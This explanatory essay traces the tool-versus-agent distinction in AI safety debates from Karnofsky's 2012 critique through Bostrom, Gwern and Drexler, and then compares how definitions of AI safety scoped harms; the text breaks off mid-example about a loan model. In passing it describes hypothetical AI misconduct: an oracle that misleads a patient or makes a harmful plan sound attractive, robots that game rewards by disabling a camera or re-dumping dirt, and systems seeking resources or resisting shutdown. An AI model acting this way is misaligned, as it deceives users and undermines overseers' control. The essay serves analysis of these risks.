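# How the distinction between tools and agents has shaped which harms the AI safety field claims

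## What are a tool and an agent?

Route-finding software such as Google Maps shows a driver the quickest way to an address, and the driver may follow it or ignore it. A driverless taxi works out a route to the same address and drives it. Since about 2011, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have used this difference to sort the systems they worry about. Tool AI works out an answer or a plan and leaves the acting to a person, while agent AI carries out its plan itself. The terms spread after a 2012 critique by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) gave Google Maps as an example of a job that suits a tool.

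By then, software was already picking targets for some weapons, placing orders on stock exchanges and choosing which videos to show people. All three uses can do harm, and some researchers called them AI safety problems. Many others left them to arms-control campaigners, financial regulators and media scholars, and the tool–agent distinction may be part of the reason.

A small engineering change can make a tool part of an agent, as when a developer connects the map's route to a steering system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. It also compares a medical system that suggests diagnoses with one that gives the treatment through connected devices. Both systems in each pair could do the same calculation.

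A tool isn't harmless by definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's "efficacy", or causal power over the world, from E.0 to E.5. A system that can act only through people but has comprehensive effects through them scores E.4, the same as a machine with moderate effects in the physical world.

### Three properties behind one word

People who call a system an agent may have any of three properties in mind, and the properties come apart.

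Autonomy means acting without further human intervention once started, whoever set the goal. Military usage is similar. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that such a weapon need not use AI, and counts mines among the examples. It leaves out software that only helps a commander decide, and so applies a distinction much like the one between tools and agents to the law of war.

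The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words, as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Yet the Department of Defense directive that sets out this definition excludes mines by name. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

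Computer scientists use the word "autonomy" differently. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. Many later authors build on that passage, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works. A land mine has a great deal of autonomy in the military sense but none in the textbook's. The military sense is the one that matters in most disputes over harm, because it concerns whether a person can still step in.

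Goal-directedness means choosing actions because they are expected to bring about some result. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing for it by checking whether a system would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently and it had a chance to learn this. The paper's smallest example is a mouse between two squares. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it does not adapt when the pipe gets wider.

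A thermostat fails the test too. If the heater were rewired to cool, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat machine learning in the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished model generally does not once its makers stop changing it. This makes it hard to give a yes or no about a particular product, because the answer depends on how much of the product's history is counted as part of it.

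Saying that a system has volition is a stronger claim than saying it has autonomy, because volition means pursuing goals that nobody gave the system. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguished "executive" from "motivational" autonomy, and in a later talk Castelfranchi (2011) called having one's own goals the true form of autonomy. Definitions of "agent" differ on whether the agent's goals are its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven, including one from 1997 in which the agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda" and one from 1999 in which it acts to meet its "design objectives".

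Volition requires an end that nobody gave the system, but not consciousness or anything like human desire. A subgoal does not qualify, because it serves an end the system already has. Safety researchers have long feared that a capable system would gather resources or protect itself from shutdown as a means to whatever end its makers had set, and goal-directedness is enough to produce that behaviour.

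Writers often don't distinguish between the properties, sometimes for good reasons. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments on how people assign causal responsibility. It treats "agent" and "autonomy" as nearly interchangeable because its experiments vary no other part of agency. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) proposes replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a minimum threshold and five scales, including separate scales for autonomy and goal-directed behaviour.

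### Six systems compared

The table applies the three properties to systems that recur in arguments about AI harm. The drone is a loitering munition, which circles until its sensors find a target. The AI agent is a product built on a language model, and it uses software and the internet to carry out multi-step tasks. Several entries are open to argument.

| System | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Volition |
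|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Yes: the victim sets it off | No: it fires whatever the blast achieves | No |
| Autonomous drone | Yes: it selects and attacks after launch | Depends: yes if it plans its approach and replans; no if it just strikes whatever matches a stored profile | No |
| Trading algorithm | Yes: it places orders without approval for each | Depends: no for a fixed rule; yes if it adjusts orders to their expected effect on profit | No |
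| Video recommender | Mostly: it picks videos unaided, but viewers can decline them | Yes, counting its training: if viewers reacted differently, retraining would change its choices | No |
| Question-answering chatbot | Little: it answers when asked and then stops | Partly, and largely through its training | No |
| AI agent | Yes, within the task a person sets | Yes: if it learns that a command works differently, it changes its plan | Nobody intends it; researchers dispute whether training could produce it |

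If "agent" means something autonomous, a land mine is an agent and a chatbot is a doubtful case. If it means something goal-directed, the land mine is not an agent, and the recommender is a more serious candidate than most people think. If it means something with volition, nothing in the table clearly qualifies. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition is broader than all three, covering anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. A land mine would seem to meet that definition, since it senses with a pressure plate and acts with a detonator.

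Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that real systems, too, can rank higher than others on one scale and lower on another. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, above ChatGPT-3.5 for autonomy but below it for the complexity of the goals it can handle. They rate a Waymo driverless taxi above both on both scales. They also note that one model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings its developers give it, so whether a system counts as a tool or an agent depends as much on its deployment as on the program itself.

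The original contrast between showing a plan and carrying it out sorts the examples differently again. A land mine has no plan to show. A recommender that lists ten videos resembles the map, but with autoplay on, it uses the same ranking to start the next video by itself. It would be odd if the importance of a recommender's harms depended on that setting, though autoplay might well make them worse.

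### Kinds of harm and the people who study them

Another set of terms classifies harms by their cause. An accident is harm that neither the designer nor the user intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is harm that someone deliberately uses the system to cause, such as political disruption with faked video. Structural risk is harm that arises from interactions among many people and systems, with no single person or malfunction to blame.

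In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for the structural category because the accident and misuse categories both focus attention on the last step of a causal chain. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still contest, the railways helped cause the First World War while working exactly as designed.

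A single event can fit more than one category. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed brittle machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. None of the three definitions mentions agency, so they can also apply to technologies that are not agents, such as a map that someone misuses or a railway timetable.

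Two research communities come up throughout the arguments over who should deal with such harms. The safety field is the researchers, funders and organisations that call their work AI safety. Many of them came to the subject because they worried that AI far more capable than any that existed at the time could cause catastrophe, up to human extinction. The ethics field is the researchers who study accountability and the social harms AI already causes, such as bias. Many of them are connected to FAccT, a yearly conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Some people belong to both fields, and much work on AI harm is done outside them.

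### Why a field's boundary matters

Researchers and funders settle what counts as AI safety as they go, in papers, grant calls and job advertisements, with no authority to rule on it. Sociologists call the arguing involved "boundary-work", a term from *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983). Gieryn studied how scientists publicly separate science from a rival by crediting science with selected characteristics that exclude the rival, whereas philosophers had long looked for the feature that makes science unique.

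Scientists emphasize different characteristics of science depending on the rival. John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England, presented science as factual and useful when he compared it with religion, and as pure theory when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both, and boundary-work can consist of choosing among true descriptions. Similarly, a researcher may sincerely believe that agents are the central danger, and that belief may still serve to keep other people's problems out of the field.

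Gieryn found that scientists use the practice to expand into territory that others claim, to monopolise authority and resources by treating rivals as outsiders, and to protect their profession's independence by placing blame elsewhere. The Edinburgh anatomists of the early nineteenth century sought a monopoly by keeping out the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull. The university refused its chair of logic to the phrenologist George Combe, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Meanwhile, physiological psychologists absorbed some phrenological ideas. A field can take over a subject without admitting the people who brought it, which bears on the later quarrels between safety and ethics researchers.

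Gieryn also described what the winners gained. American taxpayers were then providing about $1 billion a year for basic research in universities. Science teaching gave scientists jobs, and courts and government hearings called on them as experts. Lawsuits over creationism were deciding what Arkansas schools could teach in biology lessons. Gieryn thought the same style of argument was useful to disciplines and specialties within science, and the stakes are similar in AI. A grant programme for AI safety pays for whatever its managers count as AI safety, and a legislator who wants an expert on AI safety will probably call someone from that field.

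The land mine shows how a legal boundary can determine which rules apply to a weapon. It arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the directive explicitly excludes it from its rules. We can't tell from the exclusion alone why mines were left out, and they are still subject to other law. Davison's explainer for the Red Cross, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons" and notes that an international ban on anti-personnel mines dates from 1997.

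The hypothesis is that the tool–agent distinction, along with related ideas about intent and autonomy, led the AI safety field to leave the harms of autonomous weapons, algorithmic trading and recommender systems to others. The main alternative explanations are that these harms seemed minor compared with extinction, that other people were already working on them, that funders preferred other problems, and that existing regulators were already handling them. More than one explanation could be true, so the best evidence for the hypothesis would be that researchers gave agency as their reason, or that the field took up a harm only when the system causing it began to act on its own.

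## What was the debate over tool AI about?

The debate began after people repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute, a small research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match or beat people at every kind of intellectual work, and wanted the first AGI to be "Friendly", with goals that were good for humanity. In May 2011, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky discussed the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported its work. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) continued arguing by email for six weeks, then agreed to publish the exchange.

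Tallinn put the chance of an AGI disaster killing everyone at 10 percent or more, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would describe whatever engineers ended up building. Karnofsky objected more specifically that if a computer could work out the results of each possible action, its makers could have it report them and leave the acting to people. He thought the institute's research would probably make little difference in that case.

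### A program and its last line

Karnofsky sketched the program in an email and called it "Google Maps AGI". Line by line, it works like this:

1. It turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that scores any outcome by how well it meets the request.
2. It goes through a fixed list of all possible actions, one at a time.
3. For each action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed set of data.
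4. It scores that outcome with the utility function.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the action becomes the new leader.
6. At the end of the list, it reports the leading action to the user.

In symbols, the program looks for the action a that maximises U(f(a, D)), where D is the data, f predicts the outcome and U scores it. Suppose someone wants to reach the airport quickly, and the program predicts 50 minutes by the motorway, 40 by the ring road and 45 through the city centre. It checks each route in turn, keeps the fastest so far, and displays the ring road. If a programmer changes "report" to "execute" in step 6 and leaves steps 1 to 5 the same, the car sets off along the ring road.

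Karnofsky (2012) made the contrast between tools and agents public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. A tool would report the action that scored best, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that scored well. Programmers can build a tool whenever they can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software let them do this. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead display its top candidates with a score for each.

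Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe such a tool as wanting anything. The program searches for the highest score but contains no instruction to make the world match that score, so nothing in it would lead it to trick the user into taking the ring road. Users could check its reasoning and reject a bad plan before anything happened. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. By contrast, he gave the institute's hoped-for launch of a Friendly agent a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

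He also complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and agreed that the institute had not written clearly about this.

### Is a plan safer than an action?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied later in 2012 that the plain-English description of the program left out several hard problems. One is listing all possible actions. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no program could check every plan for curing a disease. That approach fails even for the Rubik's Cube, although anyone can verify a solution exactly. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A general planner has to decide which plans are worth considering, so its answer depends on how it searches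 as well as on what the user asked for. Yudkowsky added that for step 3 to outdo humanity at such problems, the planner would need to do original computer science and write its own code.

Step 6 is hard too. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A reporting program has to leave out nearly all of that, and it needs a standard for choosing what to keep. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how a reasonable standard could go wrong. A patient asks a program designed to make accurate predictions for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It answers that death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accuracy, the program may do better by telling people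 falsehoods that lead to those outcomes.

The same worry appears in *Tools versus agents*, where Armstrong imagined asking an AI to prevent human suffering. It might propose killing everyone, or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. A person would veto the first plan if the AI described it candidly, but a summary can omit the drawback or make it sound attractive. Armstrong argued that getting a tool to set out the possibilities clearly is a hard problem in its own right.

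Tallinn had pointed out a simpler weakness in 2011. Someone could connect the tool to a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the next action and carries that action out. In his example, the query is which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that adding such a loop would probably be trivial, though he was less sure that sending packets would give the machine as much power as a well-funded human. So the tool design protects people only as long as nobody who has a copy adds such a loop. Karnofsky replied that this called for security measures against reckless programmers, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness anyway.

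By 2014 the argument had moved from what a program does with its plan to how it searches for one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four "castes" of AI. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, a sovereign acts in the world with an open-ended mandate, and a tool is not designed to behave in a goal-directed way. A program that searches hard for the best plan and then prints it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it may not be one by Bostrom's. Bostrom thought that a powerful enough search would start to turn up dangerous plans whether or not its makers had meant to build an agent. He even thought that an openly agent-like structure could make a superintelligence more predictable and transparent.

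*Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's comparison of oracles, genies and sovereigns. Each could more or less imitate the others, so their ultimate capabilities don't differ. It also isn't obvious which is safest, because an oracle or a genie depends on whoever gives it orders. The guide then distinguishes how goal-directed a system is from how much say people have in what it does, which the word "tool" had conflated. An AI that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books, without trying to get better at it, would not be very goal-directed, and people would have little say in what it did. Karnofsky's proposal was mostly about human oversight, while Bostrom's objection was mostly about goal-directedness, which helps explain why neither side thought the other had answered it.

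### Would people stop at tools?

Even a perfectly safe tool would be of limited help if everybody built agents instead. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of AGI because he thought almost all software made suggestions to people. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that people look at. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and factory robots move without a person approving each step. Trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers involve a person where human advice is worth the delay, which is not the case in most code.

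In 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and has added to the essay since. Gwern's economic argument is that the better a machine gets, the more its owner loses by waiting for a person. It rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If a human who approves trades accounts for half the time each decision takes, even the best possible algorithm can only double the firm's speed. If the computer's half becomes a hundred times faster, the human accounts for 99% of the remaining delay.

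The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, even one as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People who rarely need to overrule a machine also lose the skill to do it well. Gwern thought that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents, but that there would always be pressure to build them, because people who use Google Maps want to be at their destination rather than to have directions.

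Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just quicker. A program that can choose its actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a hard case and which experiment to run next. In statistics, an adaptive trial that shifts its effort towards the treatments that are proving hardest to measure can be at least 50% more efficient than one that divides its subjects evenly. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool. An agent can restrict itself to giving advice, so its options include all of a tool's, and having more options can't make the best result worse. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help.

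The two arguments support different conclusions. The economic argument is about products that act without approval, and the intelligence argument is mostly about how programs learn. A laboratory can let a program pick its own training data and still require a person to approve everything it does outside the laboratory. Makers of translation software and self-driving cars also collect far more data from all their users than any one device could gather by exploring, which lets much of the learning happen in advance. Gwern would reply that the boundary between a program and its surroundings is never firm. Google Maps only gives advice, but so many drivers follow it that the advice changes the traffic.

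*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If a user asks it for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI, which may be better at the job than anything else the user has. The best plan could then be to put the AI in charge.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questioned the assumption, shared by both sides, that advanced AI would be a single machine and that the dispute was about the last line of its program. Earlier studies had pictured superintelligence as a rational agent pursuing a goal, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler started instead from how companies develop and use AI. Their research and development produces systems that perform tasks, such as translating a text or diagnosing an illness. This work is itself a bundle of tasks, so companies can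 automate it step by step, and the technology then improves faster and faster without any one program rewriting itself. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services". A collection of services that can develop any new service on demand would be as general as an AGI. Agents would be one kind of product it could supply, with no special role in driving progress.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) called these ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. One objection to Drexler resembles Gwern's economic argument. Bounded services may be all that a productive economy needs, but a person who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that earns it unsupervised.

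### How the predictions look now

Companies now sell AI agents widely, so Yudkowsky and Gwern were right about where demand would lead. Karnofsky had expected people to connect software to "an acting agent" only once they were very confident that it was safe, which looks too hopeful. The usual way of building an agent also resembles Tallinn's master program. Developers call a language model in a loop and let other software carry out what it writes.

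Karnofsky did better on the order of events, since chatbots that mostly answered questions were useful to millions of people before agents worked well. But his account of how such systems would arise now looks wrong. He expected researchers to understand how humans make predictions and then program the same method to run on faster hardware, and he found it hard to imagine a general intelligence emerging from trial and error. Today's models are trained on huge amounts of data, and their makers only partly understand the result. A language model has no readable list of actions with a score beside each, so its design does not provide the transparency that made tool AI attractive in 2012.

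The institute's supporters also got some things wrong. Tallinn thought a program that improved its own code was more likely to lead to superintelligence than a powerful oracle was. So far, people and AI systems have improved AI together, one model after another, which is closer to what Karnofsky and Drexler described. Four years after the report, Drexler judged that its overall model still fitted well, but admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. For example, a single language model can do the work of many specialised services, such as translation.

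Gwern's prediction about learning has a mixed record. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned a great deal by predicting text that others had already collected, without taking any actions of its own. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results, became important later. Gwern had considered the danger of agent-like behaviour arising inside a tool mostly theoretical until GPT-3 proved able to imitate agents well despite its passive training.

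None of this refutes Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer, since people often buy the riskier product. Some researchers still propose building only non-agentic AI.

### From a choice of design to a rule of scope

The debate was about which AI designs are dangerous, not which harms the field should study. The participants thought tools could cause harm too. Karnofsky called the tool he imagined "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, and he expected a greedy owner to ask it for superweapons. Tallinn agreed that the risk of misuse made it unsafe. Bostrom also accepted that someone could misuse an oracle that worked as intended.

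Their emails contain an early attempt to sort harms by the kind of research that would help. Karnofsky wrote that the "safety" the institute worked on was very different from what his tool would need. He argued that malicious users would ignore research on Friendliness, and that well-meaning users who accepted checks and balances could do without it. Tallinn conceded that such research would probably be of little use once the tool existed, and said he would group that scenario with nanotechnology or biotechnology getting out of control. This distinction leads easily to a division of labour in which AI safety deals with machines that have the wrong goals, and somebody else deals with people who have powerful machines.

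Tallinn didn't take that step. Two days later he argued that the tool was one more specimen in the "zoo" of possible AGIs, and that somebody had to study it before it was too late. In June he said that teams of humans using narrow AI, which is good only at particular tasks, were worth thinking about, and that groups like the institute were qualified to do so. Yudkowsky also argued that tools fell within his specialists' field, because judging whether a tool is safer than an agent takes the same skills as building a safe agent. In Gieryn's terms, this was boundary-work that expanded a field's territory, the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis.

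No one in these texts argues that a harm falls outside AI safety because a tool caused it. The idea that the distinction between tools and agents later became a rule for which harms the field covers is an inference from shared vocabulary and the continuing influence of some of the same people. Direct evidence would be a later researcher or funder rejecting a problem because a tool caused it.

The inference also fits poorly with the cases it is meant to explain. Yudkowsky cited high-frequency trading as an example of software that acts without asking a human first. Gwern used trading algorithms, military drones and YouTube's video recommender to illustrate the pressure to turn tools into agents. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* classed automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns, and suggested studying the failures of such everyday systems for hints about superintelligence.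 If the field had decided to study agents and ignore tools, trading algorithms and autonomous drones would have been among the first things it studied. They differ from the machines that Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about mainly in being narrow. Both men were discussing AGI from the start, and a preoccupation with general intelligence could have led safety researchers to overlook these systems even without the distinction between tools and agents.

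## How did definitions of AI safety decide which harms counted?

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found, published an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out a very broad list of research that the letter supported. Its short-term priorities included forecasting which jobs machines would take, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and protecting privacy. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also asked whether lethal autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them. A separate section on long-term priorities covered machines that surpass people at most kinds of thinking.

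Russell and colleagues took this broad view while describing the previous 20 years of AI research as mostly about building agents, in the same broad sense as Russell's textbook. They cited autonomous vehicles, trading systems and weapons as reasons to want software with strong guarantees. A builder of such a system could fail by building it incorrectly, building the wrong thing, leaving it open to attack, or losing the ability to correct it. Their example of building the wrong thing is a robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

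Autonomous weapons and trading algorithms were both on the agenda in 2015. But an open letter needs signatures, which is a reason to include the problems that each potential signer cares about, and the letter did not describe all of these problems as one field.

### Accidents

A much narrower agenda followed a year later. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, limited themselves to accidents, or "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". (Amodei had been on the 2011 call with Karnofsky and Tallinn, and the paper thanks Karnofsky for feedback.)

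They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The designer may specify the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for speed knocks over a vase that is in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera.
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should keep a lost phone and throw away a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
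- The robot may learn badly. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or apply habits from the office on a factory floor where they are dangerous.

Near the end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as "related problems". It calls research on these urgent and promising but does not cover it. Under "abuse", meaning the use of machine learning to attack or harm people, it cites a 2015 open letter about autonomous weapons. These weapons are highly autonomous, but they fell outside the paper's main subject because somebody would intend the harm. This is evidence against the idea that the tool–agent distinction determined which harms were excluded.

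In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas people can't always correct a system that directly controls an industrial process. This is close to Karnofsky's argument for tool AI, and anyone who accepted it had a reason to pay less attention to recommender systems. But Amodei and colleagues listed growing autonomy as one of three trends that could make accidents worse, and said that safety problems could exist without any of them. They used the distinction to argue that safety work was becoming more urgent, not to decide which problems it should cover.

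*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not require a harm to be catastrophic. It argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that such extreme scenarios often led to imprecise speculation. Some later readers missed this. For example, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that AI safety "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI", then cites *Concrete Problems* in the next sentence as the field's landmark paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) instead matched three of the original definitions to real-world cases to find out what they fail to address.

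### Unintended behaviour and intended functions

Policy researchers in Washington also used intent to decide what counted as a safety problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University defines AI safety as machine-learning research into the causes of "unintended behavior" and into tools that make systems safe and reliable. It divides safety problems into robustness (staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings), assurance (being easy for operators to analyse) and specification (doing what the designer meant).

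CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* says that "AI safety", though still a "fuzzy catch-all", has come to refer mainly to technical research rather than legal, political or social research. This usage restricts the field by method, so whether a harm falls within it can depend on whether an engineer or a lawyer studies it.

An accident definition can still cover weapons and trading when they fail. *AI Accidents*, a CSET brief by Arnold and Toner (2021), included financial markets and weapons platforms among the places where failures would become more damaging. A missile strike on a hospital would be an AI accident if it happened by mistake, but not if the missile's owner chose the target. CSET also studies deliberate harm. Its *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts more than 200 real incidents into six mechanisms, some intentional and some not, but its subject is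 "AI harm" rather than "AI safety".

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research, needed a definition of AI safety precise enough for counting papers. To qualify as safety research, an article must be mainly about getting AI systems to carry out their "intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. ETO staff labelled articles as safety research or not, used the labels to develop a classifier, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in their database.

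Designers seldom write down everything they intend, so ETO infers it. Without evidence to the contrary, it assumes that designers don't intend outcomes a reasonable outsider would condemn, such as a self-driving car killing someone. It counts only work on direct side effects. An article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not qualify, and neither would most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. ETO also normally excludes research agendas, so the 2015 priorities would probably not qualify. It says its definition is deliberately broad and its counts are estimates.

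It is useful to separate accidents from deliberate harm because they require different defenses. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, noise has corrupted something. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. That requires a code that depends on a secret key. Lin and colleagues therefore define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, including harm from bias, and AI security as resisting deliberate attacks.

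That leaves out the harm done when an army uses a working autonomous weapon exactly as designed, because there has been no accident and nobody has attacked the weapon's software. Amodei and colleagues had at least given such cases a separate name.

By 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, dividing AI risks into accident and misuse had become a prevailing approach. They objected that both categories focus on a single "agent", meaning a person such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. With structural risks, they argued, replacing any one person would leave the danger about the same. They compared these risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their examples included job losses, monopolies and the erosion of privacy, which restored much of the 2015 list. They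 also wanted social scientists and historians to join the work, whereas CSET's use of "AI safety" excluded social research.

### Frontier AI

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that focused on "frontier AI". According to Out-Law News, the government defined this as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This shifted the scope of AI safety from harms with a particular cause to harms from a particular kind of system. The systems covered would also change over time, because newer models would soon overtake those at the frontier in 2023.

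Harms were no longer excluded on the basis of intent. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* names both "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". It also covers some narrow AI, provided that the system could cause harm and its capabilities rival those of the leading models. The countries that signed it called fairness, bias and privacy critically important too, but they assigned these issues to others by welcoming the efforts of existing international forums.

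CFG, a European think tank, defended this focus, arguing that frontier AI raises unusual challenges and that policymakers could address them without neglecting traditional systems. One of its examples of frontier AI behaving unexpectedly is a self-driving car that endangers other road users. A self-driving car does one job, so the example suggests that even defenders of the boundary struggled to apply it consistently.

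The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a series of scientific reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), which covers the capabilities, "emerging risks" and safety of general-purpose AI. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition's idea of safety includes preventing people from using AI for "nefarious purposes". The reports' scope therefore includes a criminal getting help from a chatbot, but not a market crash caused by a specialised trading program, since such a program is not general-purpose AI.

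Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the series, also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first report covers seven areas, including economic effects, human rights, democracy and child safety. The panel's name includes "AI" but not "safety". Since Bengio helps lead both projects, the difference in scope probably comes more from what governments asked for than from his view of which harms are important.

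### Five criteria and one bad loan decision

These definitions use some mix of five criteria: whether anyone intended the harm, whether the system acted alone, how general the system is, how severe the harm could be, and whether other people already work on it. The table shows which criteria each definition uses to include or exclude a harm.

| Definition | Intent | Acting alone | Generality | Severity | Work by others |
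|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | No | No, though most examples are autonomous | Only to separate long-term from short-term work | No | No |
| Amodei and colleagues | Yes: accidents only | No, but it can make accidents worse | No | No | Perhaps: they note substantial work on the "related problems" |
| CSET | Yes: unintended behaviour only | No | No | No | No, but the research must be technical |
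| ETO | Yes, inferred where unstated | No | No | No, but effects must be direct | No |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Only to sort harms | No | No | No | No |
| *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* | No | No | Yes | Partly: stresses "substantial risks" | Yes: existing forums for bias and privacy |

None of these definitions requires the system to have acted alone. If the tool–agent distinction determined which harms counted, it did so without appearing in the written definitions.

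Much depends on the choice of criterion. Suppose a bank trains a model on its old loans to predict who will repay. The data leaves out applicants' ethnicity but includes their postcodes, and default rates were higher in some postcodes than in others. Out of 1,000 reliable applicants from each of two ethnic groups, the model approves 900 from one and 700 from the other.

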